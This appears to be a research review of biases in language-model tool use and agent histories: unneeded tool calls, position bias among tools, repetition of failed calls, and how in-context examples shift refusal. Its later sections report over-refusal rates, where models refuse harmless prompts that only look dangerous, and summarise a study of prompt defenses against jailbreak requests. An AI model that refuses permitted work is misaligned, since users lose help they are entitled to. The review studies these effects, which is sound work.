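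Contextual calibration would probably increase unnecessary tool calls. Gong and colleagues found that an empty message never made the call token the most probable one, so correcting for the bias measured on a content-free input would add calls to a model that already makes too many. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the bias on real requests. Their method also avoids batch calibration's assumption that a call is right half of the time, but it requires access to the model's internal activity.

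This lean was present before training to act as an assistant. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probability of a call at m = 0 was 96% before that training and 89% after it. The lean also remained when reasoning was switched on in the trained model, with the probability of a call at m = 0 rising slightly, to 93%. Reasoning still raised accuracy on no-call cases from 36% to 59%, because it moved the margin towards "no call" in the cases where information was missing.

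### Saving calls without losing the needed ones

Instead of calling a tool, a model can ask the user a question or answer directly. Often it could answer directly, and a call wastes time and money. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the When2Tool benchmark to measure this waste. Its tasks range from easy ones, such as adding 20 and 20, to ones that almost always need a tool, such as looking up a fictional event. The main test set has 2,250 tasks, a third of them easy.

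With no instruction about when to use tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls, roughly one to two per task. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks.

Sun and colleagues then tried prompts that discourage calls, and compared them with a method of their own that uses a probe. The table shows the calls saved per task and the change in accuracy, averaged over the six models:

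| Method | Easy tasks: calls saved | Easy tasks: accuracy | Hard tasks: calls saved | Hard tasks: accuracy | All tasks: calls saved | All tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | 0.09 | −0.3 | 0.04 | −1.9 | 0.06 | −1.0 |
| "Use sparingly" | 0.55 | −6.3 | 0.35 | −11.1 | 0.46 | −8.4 |
| "Do not use any tools" | 0.72 | −18.1 | 0.69 | −41.4 | 0.71 | −28.7 |
| Probe | 0.66 | −1.1 | 0.24 | −0.8 | 0.48 | −1.7 |

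Telling the models to call a tool only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them to use tools sparingly removed many calls, including calls on hard tasks, where the models usually fail without a tool. A prompt that lowered the log-odds of every call by the same amount would first remove the calls the model was least likely to make. If the model were most likely to call a tool when it most needed one, these would be mostly unneeded calls.

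Chen and colleagues found that a model's probability of calling a search tool can be almost unrelated to whether it needs the tool. They asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model factual questions about people and things of varying fame. Without searching, it answered only 29% of the questions correctly, but the probability it gave the call token was nearly the same for famous and obscure subjects.

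The models nevertheless contain information about whether a task needs a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity just before it replies, to predict whether the model would fail the task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also did well within each difficulty level, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

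To use the prediction, the software starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The "use sparingly" prompt reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy five times as much. The Llama models only partly followed the opening sentence, so for them the software had to start the reply in the format of a direct answer or a tool call.

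Prompting the models to reason about whether they needed a tool was less reliable. It reduced tool calls on easy tasks, but the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model often wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

Developers can also adjust the call rate directly, using a technique called steering. Chen and colleagues computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between requests where the call token was likely and requests where it was unlikely, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Without steering, the call rates of five models ranged from 7% to 83%. Subtracting twice the difference lowered all five rates to zero, and adding twice the difference raised four of them to 100% and the fifth to 82%. With live web search, steering raised the small Qwen3 model's accuracy on the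 factual questions from 29% to 56%, using about 1.1 searches per question.

The extra calls fell mostly on questions about obscure subjects, although before steering the model had been about equally inclined to search for every question. Steering therefore did more than add the same constant to the log-odds of a search on each request. This may be because steering changes the activations midway through the network, where later layers can combine the change with what the model has computed about the question.

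The unsteered rates also show that a model's tendency to over-call can vary between tests. The small Qwen3 model called a tool on only 7% of questions in Chen and colleagues' tests, while a Qwen3 model of the same size made at least 2,100 calls on the 2,250 tasks of When2Tool. The tasks, tools and system prompts all differed.

### How the wording changes the call rate

Even small changes in wording can matter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models the same questions in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. A fixed description of the available tools came first. In one set of questions, about the structure of molecules, a tool could supply the answer directly. The table gives three models' average call rates on these questions, with the gap between the highest and lowest wording in brackets:

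| Set-up | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tool description | 84% (43 points) | 50% (27 points) | 89% (22 points) |
| Second tool description | 97% (7 points) | 94% (6 points) | 100% (0 points) |
| Third tool description | 88% (34 points) | 64% (30 points) | 98% (11 points) |
| Standard description, no instruction on the answer's format | 83% (35 points) | 68% (21 points) | 95% (8 points) |

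One rewritten description almost removed the effect of the question's wording, but another left much of it. Moving the description into the system prompt also changed a model's call rate for a given wording of the question by up to 50 percentage points.

Asking for only the answer lowered tool-call rates the most, perhaps because a model can treat this as an instruction not to call a tool first. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model called a tool on at most 3% of questions with this wording and on at least 61% with any other. But overall, the six models responded so differently to the five wordings that a developer cannot assume a wording that works for one model will work for another.

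These changes affected accuracy because models did much better with the tool. On the molecule questions, models were right at least 97% of the time when they called it, so their accuracy rose and fell with their call rates. The models could use the tool's result under every wording, but they did not always call the tool to get it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the result directly into the prompt, no model's accuracy varied by more than six points across wordings.

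Switching from plain-text calls to the models' own tool-calling format also solved the problem for molecules. All three models tested this way called the tool every time. The switch did not solve the problem in mathematics, where the tools supply only intermediate results and Qwen3-8B's call rate still ranged from 24% to 84%.

The number of tools in the prompt can also affect whether a model uses them. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of assistants that operate a computer, normally selects relevant tools for each task. Listing all 158 tools instead made models less likely to use any. Shuffling the tool descriptions, normally in alphabetical order, also changed performance considerably, mainly on tasks where the tools were no help.

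### Choosing between interchangeable tools

To measure bias in tool choice, researchers need equally good tools. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. They ran each request five times and rotated the list of tools, as Zheng and colleagues did with answer options, so that every tool appeared once in each position.

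An unbiased model would choose each tool 20% of the time. To measure the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues add up the differences between the actual shares and 20%, ignoring their signs, and halve the total. If one tool gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, the bias is (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) / 2, or 0.4. The maximum with five tools is 0.8. They apply the same formula to the five positions in the list:

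| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards particular positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Every model favored certain tools and certain positions in the list, even though each wrote a short chain of reasoning before choosing. Within a group of tools, one bias was usually high and the other low. This is partly because, once the list has rotated, a model that always picks the same tool has picked every position equally often, and a model that always picks the first position has picked every tool equally often.

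The closer a tool's description was in meaning to the request, the more often the model tended to choose it, and this predicted its choices better than any other factor. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest filtering for the relevant tools and then picking one at random. This removes most of the bias because the model no longer makes the final choice. It makes sense only when the remaining tools are interchangeable, since a random pick also ignores differences in quality.

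Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured the effect of order on newer models by offering two tools with identical listings. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both chose the first tool about 86% of the time and the second 14%. The direction of the bias varies by model. In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

The gap also depended on what the listings contained. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was 47 points when the two descriptions were equivalent but not identical, and zero when only one tool covered the region or language that the user needed. When one tool was praised in its description but had a numerical limit too low for the task, the model favoured the second position by 71 points. A constant preference for the first position could explain the first two results, because strong evidence for one tool would outweigh it.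 It cannot explain the third, where the effect of order itself changed with the content. Subtracting a position preference measured on identical tools would have made the bias toward the second position worse.

Wang found that adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, such as calling it world-class, raised the tool's share by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. With the praise added, nano chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low in 51% of cases, up from 16%. Listing the tools' limits as separate fields and leaving out the sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

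### Examples of tool use

The studies described so far in this section show that the call rate and the choice of tool depend on the prompt. None of them varies the examples in the prompt, so they don't show how the number, balance or order of examples affects either one.

The closest test of examples is in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), which added usage examples to one tool's description and left the competing description unchanged. GPT-4.1 used the tool with examples in 47.3% of cases and the other in 41.9%. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 46.7% and 29.3%. The examples raised the log-odds of choosing a tool by about 0.12 for GPT-4.1 and 0.47 for Qwen, compared with 1.8 for being listed first in Wang's test of identical listings. This comparison is rough because the models differ. The examples showed how to use the tool but not when to choose it over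 another, and they also made its description longer and more detailed, which may explain part of the preference.

*GenTool* (2025) added demonstrations related to the test cases to the prompts of several GPT models. Nearly all of their scores fell, and GPT-3.5's fell the most. The paper concludes that the models rely on memorised knowledge and have not truly learned to use tools. A bias towards the tools in the demonstrations could also have lowered the scores, but the paper does not report how often the models chose those tools.

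In *Meta-Tool*, Kumar (2026) gave a three-billion-parameter Llama model between zero and five examples. With documentation in the prompt, five examples raised the average success rate on four benchmarks from 25.5% to 47.0%. Success rose from 2% to 38% on calls to online services and from 24% to 64% on database queries, but by only four points on command-line tasks. Kumar measured whether the task succeeded, which depends on calling a tool, choosing the right action and writing it in the correct format. Most of the gain on online services may come from learning the format, which that benchmark checks strictly. The results therefore don't show whether the examples made the model more inclined to call a tool.

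Anthropic's *Define tools* describes an optional field where developers can put such examples, in the form of sample inputs that help Claude understand how to use a tool. LiteLLM makes software that connects applications to different models, and its guide *Anthropic Tool Input Examples* recommends the field for complex tools, such as those with optional settings or strict input formats.

The field holds only valid inputs to a tool, so every example in it shows a call, and none can show a request that the model should answer directly. If calls behave like labels, majority label bias would make the model call tools more often. To test this, a researcher could keep the tools and requests fixed, replace some of the example calls with direct answers, and count how often the model calls a tool.

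## When an agent's own earlier actions serve as examples

An agent works through a task in steps, writing an action such as a tool call, getting back a result, and then writing the next action. The software around the model usually keeps this history in the prompt. At the tenth step, the prompt therefore contains nine earlier situations, each followed by the action the model took, in the same format as the action it now has to write. These pairs have the form of demonstrations, although nobody chose them or checked that the actions were right.

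An agent's earlier actions may also reinforce themselves. If an agent tends to search the web, each search adds another example of searching to the prompt, which could make the next search more likely. The number of past searches is evidence only of the agent's own tendency to search, unlike the labels of randomly drawn reviews, which are evidence of how common each label is. The results of the searches can show whether searching was a good idea.

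### Imitation in long tasks

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies "conversational inertia". They looked for it in the attention weights of the model's last layer, averaged over all heads. For each token of a new reply, they added up the attention to tokens within five positions of the same place in earlier replies, because a model copying its old replies word by word would attend to those tokens. Attention to earlier replies rose steadily as the history grew, while attention to the environment's messages stayed about level.

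The matching positions received only about 2% of all attention in Qwen3-8B and 1.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this would occur without harmful imitation, because replies in a fixed format have the same words in the same places. Qwen3-8B, which gave these positions more attention, also repeated its last action more often in a crafting game based on Minecraft (28% of the time, compared with 6% for Llama). Wan and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this attention pattern causes failures.

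They then varied how much history the agent kept, in eight text environments: a maze, household tasks, an online shop, the crafting game, a frozen lake with holes to avoid, Hangman, the number puzzle 2048 and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. The window method kept only the last six rounds, each made of a message from the environment and the agent's reply. Periodic clearing let the history grow and, when it reached twelve rounds, deleted all but the latest one. A variant of clearing also kept a summary of what it deleted. The table gives average scores out of 100:

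| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, clearing beat the window by four points, with standard errors of about 0.6. Both methods keep about six rounds of history on average, so the amount of history does not explain the difference. A window always contains the last six actions, so an agent stuck in a loop always has six examples of the loop in its prompt. Clearing removes most of them at once. For Llama, the two methods scored almost the same.

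Keeping too little history also lowered the score. Qwen3-8B scored 62.2 when it kept only its latest round at every step, which was lower than with the six-round window but well above its score with full history.

These comparisons change the length of the prompt and the information in it as well as the number of examples. A smaller test in the maze comes closer to varying the examples alone. Wan and colleagues started the agent from the same position but planted four earlier moves in its history, either a direct route (left, left, up, up) or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). The agent did worse after the loop under every method, scoring 3.1 with the six-round window (equivalent to reaching the goal in 2 of 64 attempts) and 32.8 with periodic clearing (21 of 64). The window dropped the planted moves within a few steps, but by then the agent had probably added similar moves of its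 own. This is direct evidence that the quality of earlier actions affects later ones, though it comes from a single starting position.

### Where the full history was better

GPT-4o mini did better with its full history in two environments. On household tasks, it scored 62.0 with the full history, 52.5 with the window and 54.5 with clearing. In the online shop, the corresponding scores were 45.5, 37.8 and 39.8. On Rush Hour, Llama scored about the same with its full history (38.2) as with the window (38.0), but higher with clearing (40.5).

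Household tasks often involve searching a series of places, and an agent that forgets where it has looked will look there again. Wan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B sixteen times on each of 50 such tasks. Clearing, which can leave up to eleven rounds in the prompt, beat the six-round window by at least 30 points on nine tasks and lost by that much on one. The longer history also did harm in some cases. In one task, the agent got an unexpected result, apparently concluded that the task was impossible, and wrote "exit" repeatedly until the next clearing.

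The best amount of history to keep therefore depends on the task. In a test of web research, a specialised research agent answered 29.3% of questions correctly when it cut its history from twelve rounds to six, and 25.0% when it cleared everything. Replacing the history with only a summary gave 27.7%, but made the agent overconfident. It answered before the step limit in 64% of cases instead of 29%, and those early answers were right 37% of the time instead of 56%.

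### Training on pairs of actions

Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist inertia, using the difference between what a model does with a long history and with a short one. At each step they had the model propose one action from its full history and another from the last six rounds. They carried out the long-history action, so that the agent kept drifting into the kind of situation that the training should help it escape. If the two actions differed, the pair became a training example in which the short-history action was the preferred one. Nobody had to judge which action was better. They collected 1,000 pairs from each environment and adjusted 0.4% of the model's parameters to reduce this quantity:

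loss = −ln σ( β × (log-odds after training − log-odds before training) )

The log-odds compare the short-history action with the long-history one, both given the short history. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, and β, set to 0.01, controls how strongly each pair counts. The loss falls as the short-history action becomes more likely relative to the long-history one.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. The trained model with its full history still scored lower than the untrained model with periodic clearing, so training did not make clearing unnecessary. Training had almost no effect on Llama, whose scores changed by −0.4 to +0.6 points. Wan and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker inertia.

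The method assumes that the short-history action is usually better. This was true on average for Qwen3-8B, but an agent trained this way on tasks that need a long memory could learn to prefer actions that ignore earlier information it needs. After training, Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the frozen lake with its full history (70.0) than with either shorter history (68.2 and 68.4).

### Failed tool calls

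When a tool call fails, the software normally adds both the call and the error message to the prompt, so that the model can learn from the mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this makes the same call less likely. The tests covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failing call was a correct call with one deliberate fault, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name. Gumaan defines the corrective gain of the record as

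gain = ln P(failed call | prompt before the attempt) − ln P(failed call | prompt with the call and its error)

A positive gain means that the record made the failed call less likely. The gain was negative for all six models, averaging −17.4 nats for a whole call, or about −1 per token, so the record made the failed call more likely. Such large figures are hard to interpret because any exact string of twenty tokens starts with a tiny probability, so Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

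The rise varied widely between models, with the failed call's share reaching 0.88 in the smallest model but only 0.25 in a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters. If the models had always chosen the most probable token, they would have written the failed call word for word in 19% of cases after the attempt and in none before it. Nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models. Two of the other three models never repeated a call exactly.

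To find out whether the models misread the error or copied the call, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." The rise in the failed call's log-probability then splits into two parts:

effect of the call's text = ln P(failed call | prompt, call, neutral message) − ln P(failed call | prompt before the attempt)

effect of the error = ln P(failed call | prompt, call, error message) − ln P(failed call | prompt, call, neutral message)

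The two parts add up to the negative of the gain. The call's text accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The error message raised the probability slightly further, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, on repairing faulty Python programs, the error message lowered the probability of the failed program, but the program's text raised it by far more.

Because the correct call shares most of its words with the failed one, copying also raised its log-probability, but only by 4.3 nats. The failed call's log-probability therefore rose about 13 nats more than the correct call's. Recency bias explains little of this effect, since moving the failure earlier in the history reduced it by only 0.9 nats in the two models Gumaan used for such variations. A second failure of the same call increased the effect by 3.3 nats.

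### Four remedies for repeated calls

If the text of the failed call causes most of the effect, removing it should help more than improving the message. Replacing the call with a short description, such as a note that an argument had the wrong format, removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit did not come from the description's wording. An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by 0.07 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero.

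Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, work on 24 tasks for up to six steps each. The model always chose the most probable token. Besides the description and the instruction, Gumaan tested a ban, in which the software stops the model from completing any call that has already failed, and a clean restart, which deletes the failed call and its error from the prompt.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one exactly | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
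|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Keep both, add an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replace with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keep both, ban the call | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Clean restart | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Only the ban clearly reduced exact repeats. The description and the instruction also reduced them, the instruction by less, but with so few tasks both reductions could be due to chance. The agent did not solve any more tasks with the ban. In one run, it kept making the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which avoided an exact repeat without improving the call. The instruction helped the agent solve four more tasks, but Gumaan does not identify why.

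Reducing repetition can prevent only some of the errors that a model this small makes. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary text where the task required a tool call, for example saying it had cancelled a meeting when it had not.

### Why clearing helped but a clean restart did not

Periodic clearing gave the best average scores in the tests by Wan and colleagues, but the clean restart produced by far the most repetition in Gumaan's tests. The two methods leave the model with different prompts. Clearing deletes up to eleven rounds at a time and keeps the latest one, and by then the agent's situation has usually changed. In the maze, for instance, the agent is in a new position, so the model gets a prompt it has not seen before. A clean restart deletes only the failed call and its error. A failed call usually changes nothing in the office, so the model gets the same prompt that led to the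 failed call.

Gumaan's agent always picked the most probable token, so an identical prompt had to produce an identical call. In a run of five identical failures, four are repeats, which gives the 80% in the table. Wan and colleagues used random sampling to avoid such loops.

A clean restart could well reduce repetition when the software samples tokens. Suppose a faulty call has a probability of 0.60 in the clean prompt, and the record of its failure adds 1 to its log-odds, which raises the probability to 0.80. The chance that the next three attempts all repeat the faulty call is then 22% with clean restarts and at least 52% with the record left in. If the software always picks the most probable token, the chance is 100% in both cases.

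The restart also seems to conflict with Gumaan's measurements, in which the failed call had a share of only 0.06 in the clean prompt. But Gumaan had constructed those failing calls, and the models were unlikely to write them unprompted. When an agent makes its own mistakes, the failed call is by definition one that the clean prompt makes likely. Gumaan concludes that the prompt after a failure must differ from the prompt before it, without including the failed call. The first condition follows logically for an agent that always picks the most probable token, while the second rests on measurements of small models.

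### Larger models

In each model family Gumaan tested, the effect was weaker in the larger model because it copied less, not because it made better use of the error message. A line fitted to the effect across all six models reaches zero at 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan rightly does not treat the estimate as a forecast.

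Large models are still influenced by their own earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up a number each turn and add it to a running total. To test the effect of earlier errors, they rewrote the models' previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and this was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues note that this reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing earlier turns reduced the effect in models that did not reason.

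Reasoning gives less protection when the history contains a whole faulty solution. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution by another model and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On 13 competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 55% to 31% and that of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%. The strongest models lost much less, with GPT-5 falling from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%. Telling the open models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect, much as error messages did not stop Gumaan's models from copying.

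Some large commercial models do repeat their mistakes when nobody corrects them. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) report that the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding when the conversation contained wrong answers, either from the user or from the model's own earlier turns. Each model was tested on coding problems it had already failed once and was not told that the earlier answer was wrong, so this was a harder test than a failed tool call with an error message.

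Larger models can therefore be misled by their own history, but none of these studies measured whether seeing a failed call and its error makes a model more likely to repeat the call. Gumaan's figures apply to models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest a much smaller effect in strong reasoning models, though those results are for mathematics rather than tool use.

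### Retries in coding agents

Contamination of this kind could make an agent's second and third attempts at a task less useful than its first. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this by giving the first attempt a probability of success p₀ and every later attempt a lower one, p₁, because the failed attempts are still in the prompt:

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K−1)

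The coding company Verdent reported that its agent solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each retry had the same chance of success as the first attempt, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The reported figure instead fits a success rate of 11.3% for each retry, if both retries have the same rate. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that a failed attempt makes errors about seven times as likely at each step of a retry, and advises developers to clear the prompt before retrying.

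The fit is weak evidence for contamination, because a formula with one free number can always match one reported figure. Differences in difficulty would produce the same pattern, since the problems an agent fails at first are harder than average, and later attempts at them should succeed less often even from a clean prompt. Yang's comparison shows this drop in two other coding agents that started afresh on each attempt. They solved 49.5% and 44.1% of problems within five attempts, but would have solved 86.7% and 79.0% if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed.

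A better test comes from Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, who used a small monitoring model to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail and then restarted them with the same model and no history. In one version the new attempt started from nothing. In the other it could inspect the code changes from the stopped attempt and apply or ignore them. The table shows the share of problems solved with the monitor at its most sensitive setting:

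| Model | No restart | Restart from nothing | Restart with the old code changes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

Restarting from nothing gained little, partly because the monitor also stopped some attempts that would have succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B, 27.5% of those attempts failed after a restart from nothing, compared with 8.8% when the old changes were available. Keeping the changes used 44% more tokens than a single attempt, while restarting from nothing used 18% more. The researchers chose not to pass on a written summary of the stopped attempt, because they had found that long summaries led the new attempt to return to the old one's faulty reasoning.

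## Refusing a request

Examples in the prompt could also push an assistant towards answering or refusing a request. This matters most for harmless requests, which an assistant might refuse after seeing examples of refusals. *XSTest* (2023), a common test of this over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. In the original tests, one version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Adding a safety system prompt raised the share that a Mistral model fully refused from 0.8% to 9.6%.

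### Why refusal may be steadier than a label

Developers train models directly on which requests to refuse, so a model already has a tendency to refuse or comply before it sees any demonstrations, whereas it has little reason to prefer "foo" to "bar" as a label. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) measured how strongly such training determines the start of a reply. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, with each harmful request answered by a stock refusal sentence and a reason. When the trained model received a harmful request, the entropy of its first token averaged 0.04. With two possible tokens, that would mean a probability of over 99% for one of them. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, the entropy was 0.25, so its first token was less predictable.

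Examples in the prompt should affect borderline requests most, because a firm decision is hard to change. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 5 for a harmful request and −0.4 for a harmless one that looks dangerous, and examples of refusals add 0.69 to both. The probability of refusal rises from 99.3% to 99.7% for the harmful request and from 40% to 57% for the harmless one, so the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless request than to answer it.

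Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, June 2026) gave Qwen3-8B more than 23,000 harmless and harmful prompts, with and without a system prompt describing the user, for example as an assistant in a children's homework programme. Adding the system prompt extremely rarely changed a response to a refusal, which they attribute to alignment training. They mention this in passing in a study of whether models can explain their own behaviour. They give no exact rate, report it for only one model, and varied system prompts rather than examples.

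Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that whether a model refuses a request depends on the mix of demonstrations in the prompt and their order. The latest demonstrations have the most influence, as in recency bias. They also tested one model at several stages of training and found that training on preferred responses made its refusals less sensitive to harmless examples.

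### The wording of refusal examples

The clearest evidence on examples and over-refusal comes from base models, which have had no training as assistants. Kim and Kim gave three of them a prompt with five examples, three of which were responses to harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and changed only whether these responses contained a stock refusal sentence, a reason or both. The table shows the share of requests that the models then answered, using XSTest for the harmless requests and a set called MaliciousInstruct for the harmful ones:

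| Model | Harmless: sentence and reason | Harmless: sentence only | Harmless: reason only | Harmful: sentence and reason | Harmful: reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 58% | 81% | 3% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 52% | 72% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63% | 58% | 81% | 3% | 7% |

Leaving out the stock sentence raised the share of harmless requests answered by 18 to 29 points, but worsened results on harmful requests by up to four points. The sentence may work like a label word. It is short, opens the reply and hardly varies, so a model can copy it regardless of the request. A reason is harder to copy because it refers to the specific request.

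These models had not been trained to refuse requests, so the prompt probably influenced them more than it would a fully trained assistant. Kim and Kim also put the same number of safety examples in every prompt, so their results don't show how the number or order of refusals affects over-refusal.

Evidence from aligned models is older and less detailed. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites work from 2023 which found that examples of refusals make models more resistant to attack. Ray and Bhalani (2024), in *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, found that examples and other changes to the prompt greatly reduced over-refusal, with examples working best for Llama 2. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused significantly less often with two examples than with one, but for most models the number of refusals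 stayed fairly stable as examples were added.

### Safety examples and system prompts

In February 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested examples together with two kinds of system prompt. A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe assistant, while a task prompt tells it that its task is to respond safely. They added three examples of either harmless questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. All the test requests were adversarial, meaning that they were written to get around the model's training. The table shows the change in the share of safe responses, in percentage points, on a set of harmful requests. The averages are calculated from the five models' results:

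| Model | Role prompt, harmless examples | Role prompt, refusal examples | Task prompt, harmless examples | Task prompt, refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
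| Average | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that examples raise safety under role prompts, by up to 4.5 points, and lower it under task prompts, by up to 21.2. The largest drop came from harmless examples, while refusal examples lowered safety by at most 15.9 points. The benefit for role prompts is doubtful, because the reported averages of +2.0 and +2.2 leave out the reasoning model, which the averages for task prompts include. With all five models counted, examples lowered average safety across the study's four test sets by 0.6 to 0.9 points under role prompts and by 3.0 to 4.0 under task prompts.

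The study also used XSTest, but its results don't show whether examples cause over-refusal. With a role prompt and harmless examples, the share of safe responses changed by −1.1 to +0.5 points in four models and fell by 5.5 points in the reasoning model. But the researchers pooled XSTest's harmless and unsafe prompts, and counted refusals as safe even when the request was harmless. They report refusal rates separately, but don't compare them with and without examples.

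They hypothesize that examples reinforce the identity set by a role prompt but draw attention away from the instruction in a task prompt, though they did not measure attention. If the cause were longer prompts diluting attention, both kinds of system prompt should weaken, since both come before the examples. The refusal examples were also longer than the harmless ones, yet they did less damage to task prompts in two of the five models. Majority label bias doesn't explain the results either, because three examples of refusals should have made refusal more likely, but under task prompts they lowered safety in four of the five models.

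### An earlier exchange in the same conversation

Jordan tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. The questions were designed to be borderline, and Claude Opus 5 answered them 29.3% of the time when asked directly. When the conversation began with a factual question on the same topic, which the models normally answered, all nine answered the opinion question 4 to 35 percentage points less often. If the models had copied their previous action, they would have answered more often. The factual question may have made an opinion seem out of place.

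After refusing an unrelated request, five models answered the opinion question 12 to 31 points less often, as expected if they were copying the refusal. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 answered it 17 and 11 points more often. One earlier exchange can therefore greatly change a deployed model's decision on borderline questions, but the direction of the change depends on the model and not only on whether it answered or refused the earlier request.

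### Asking again and rewording

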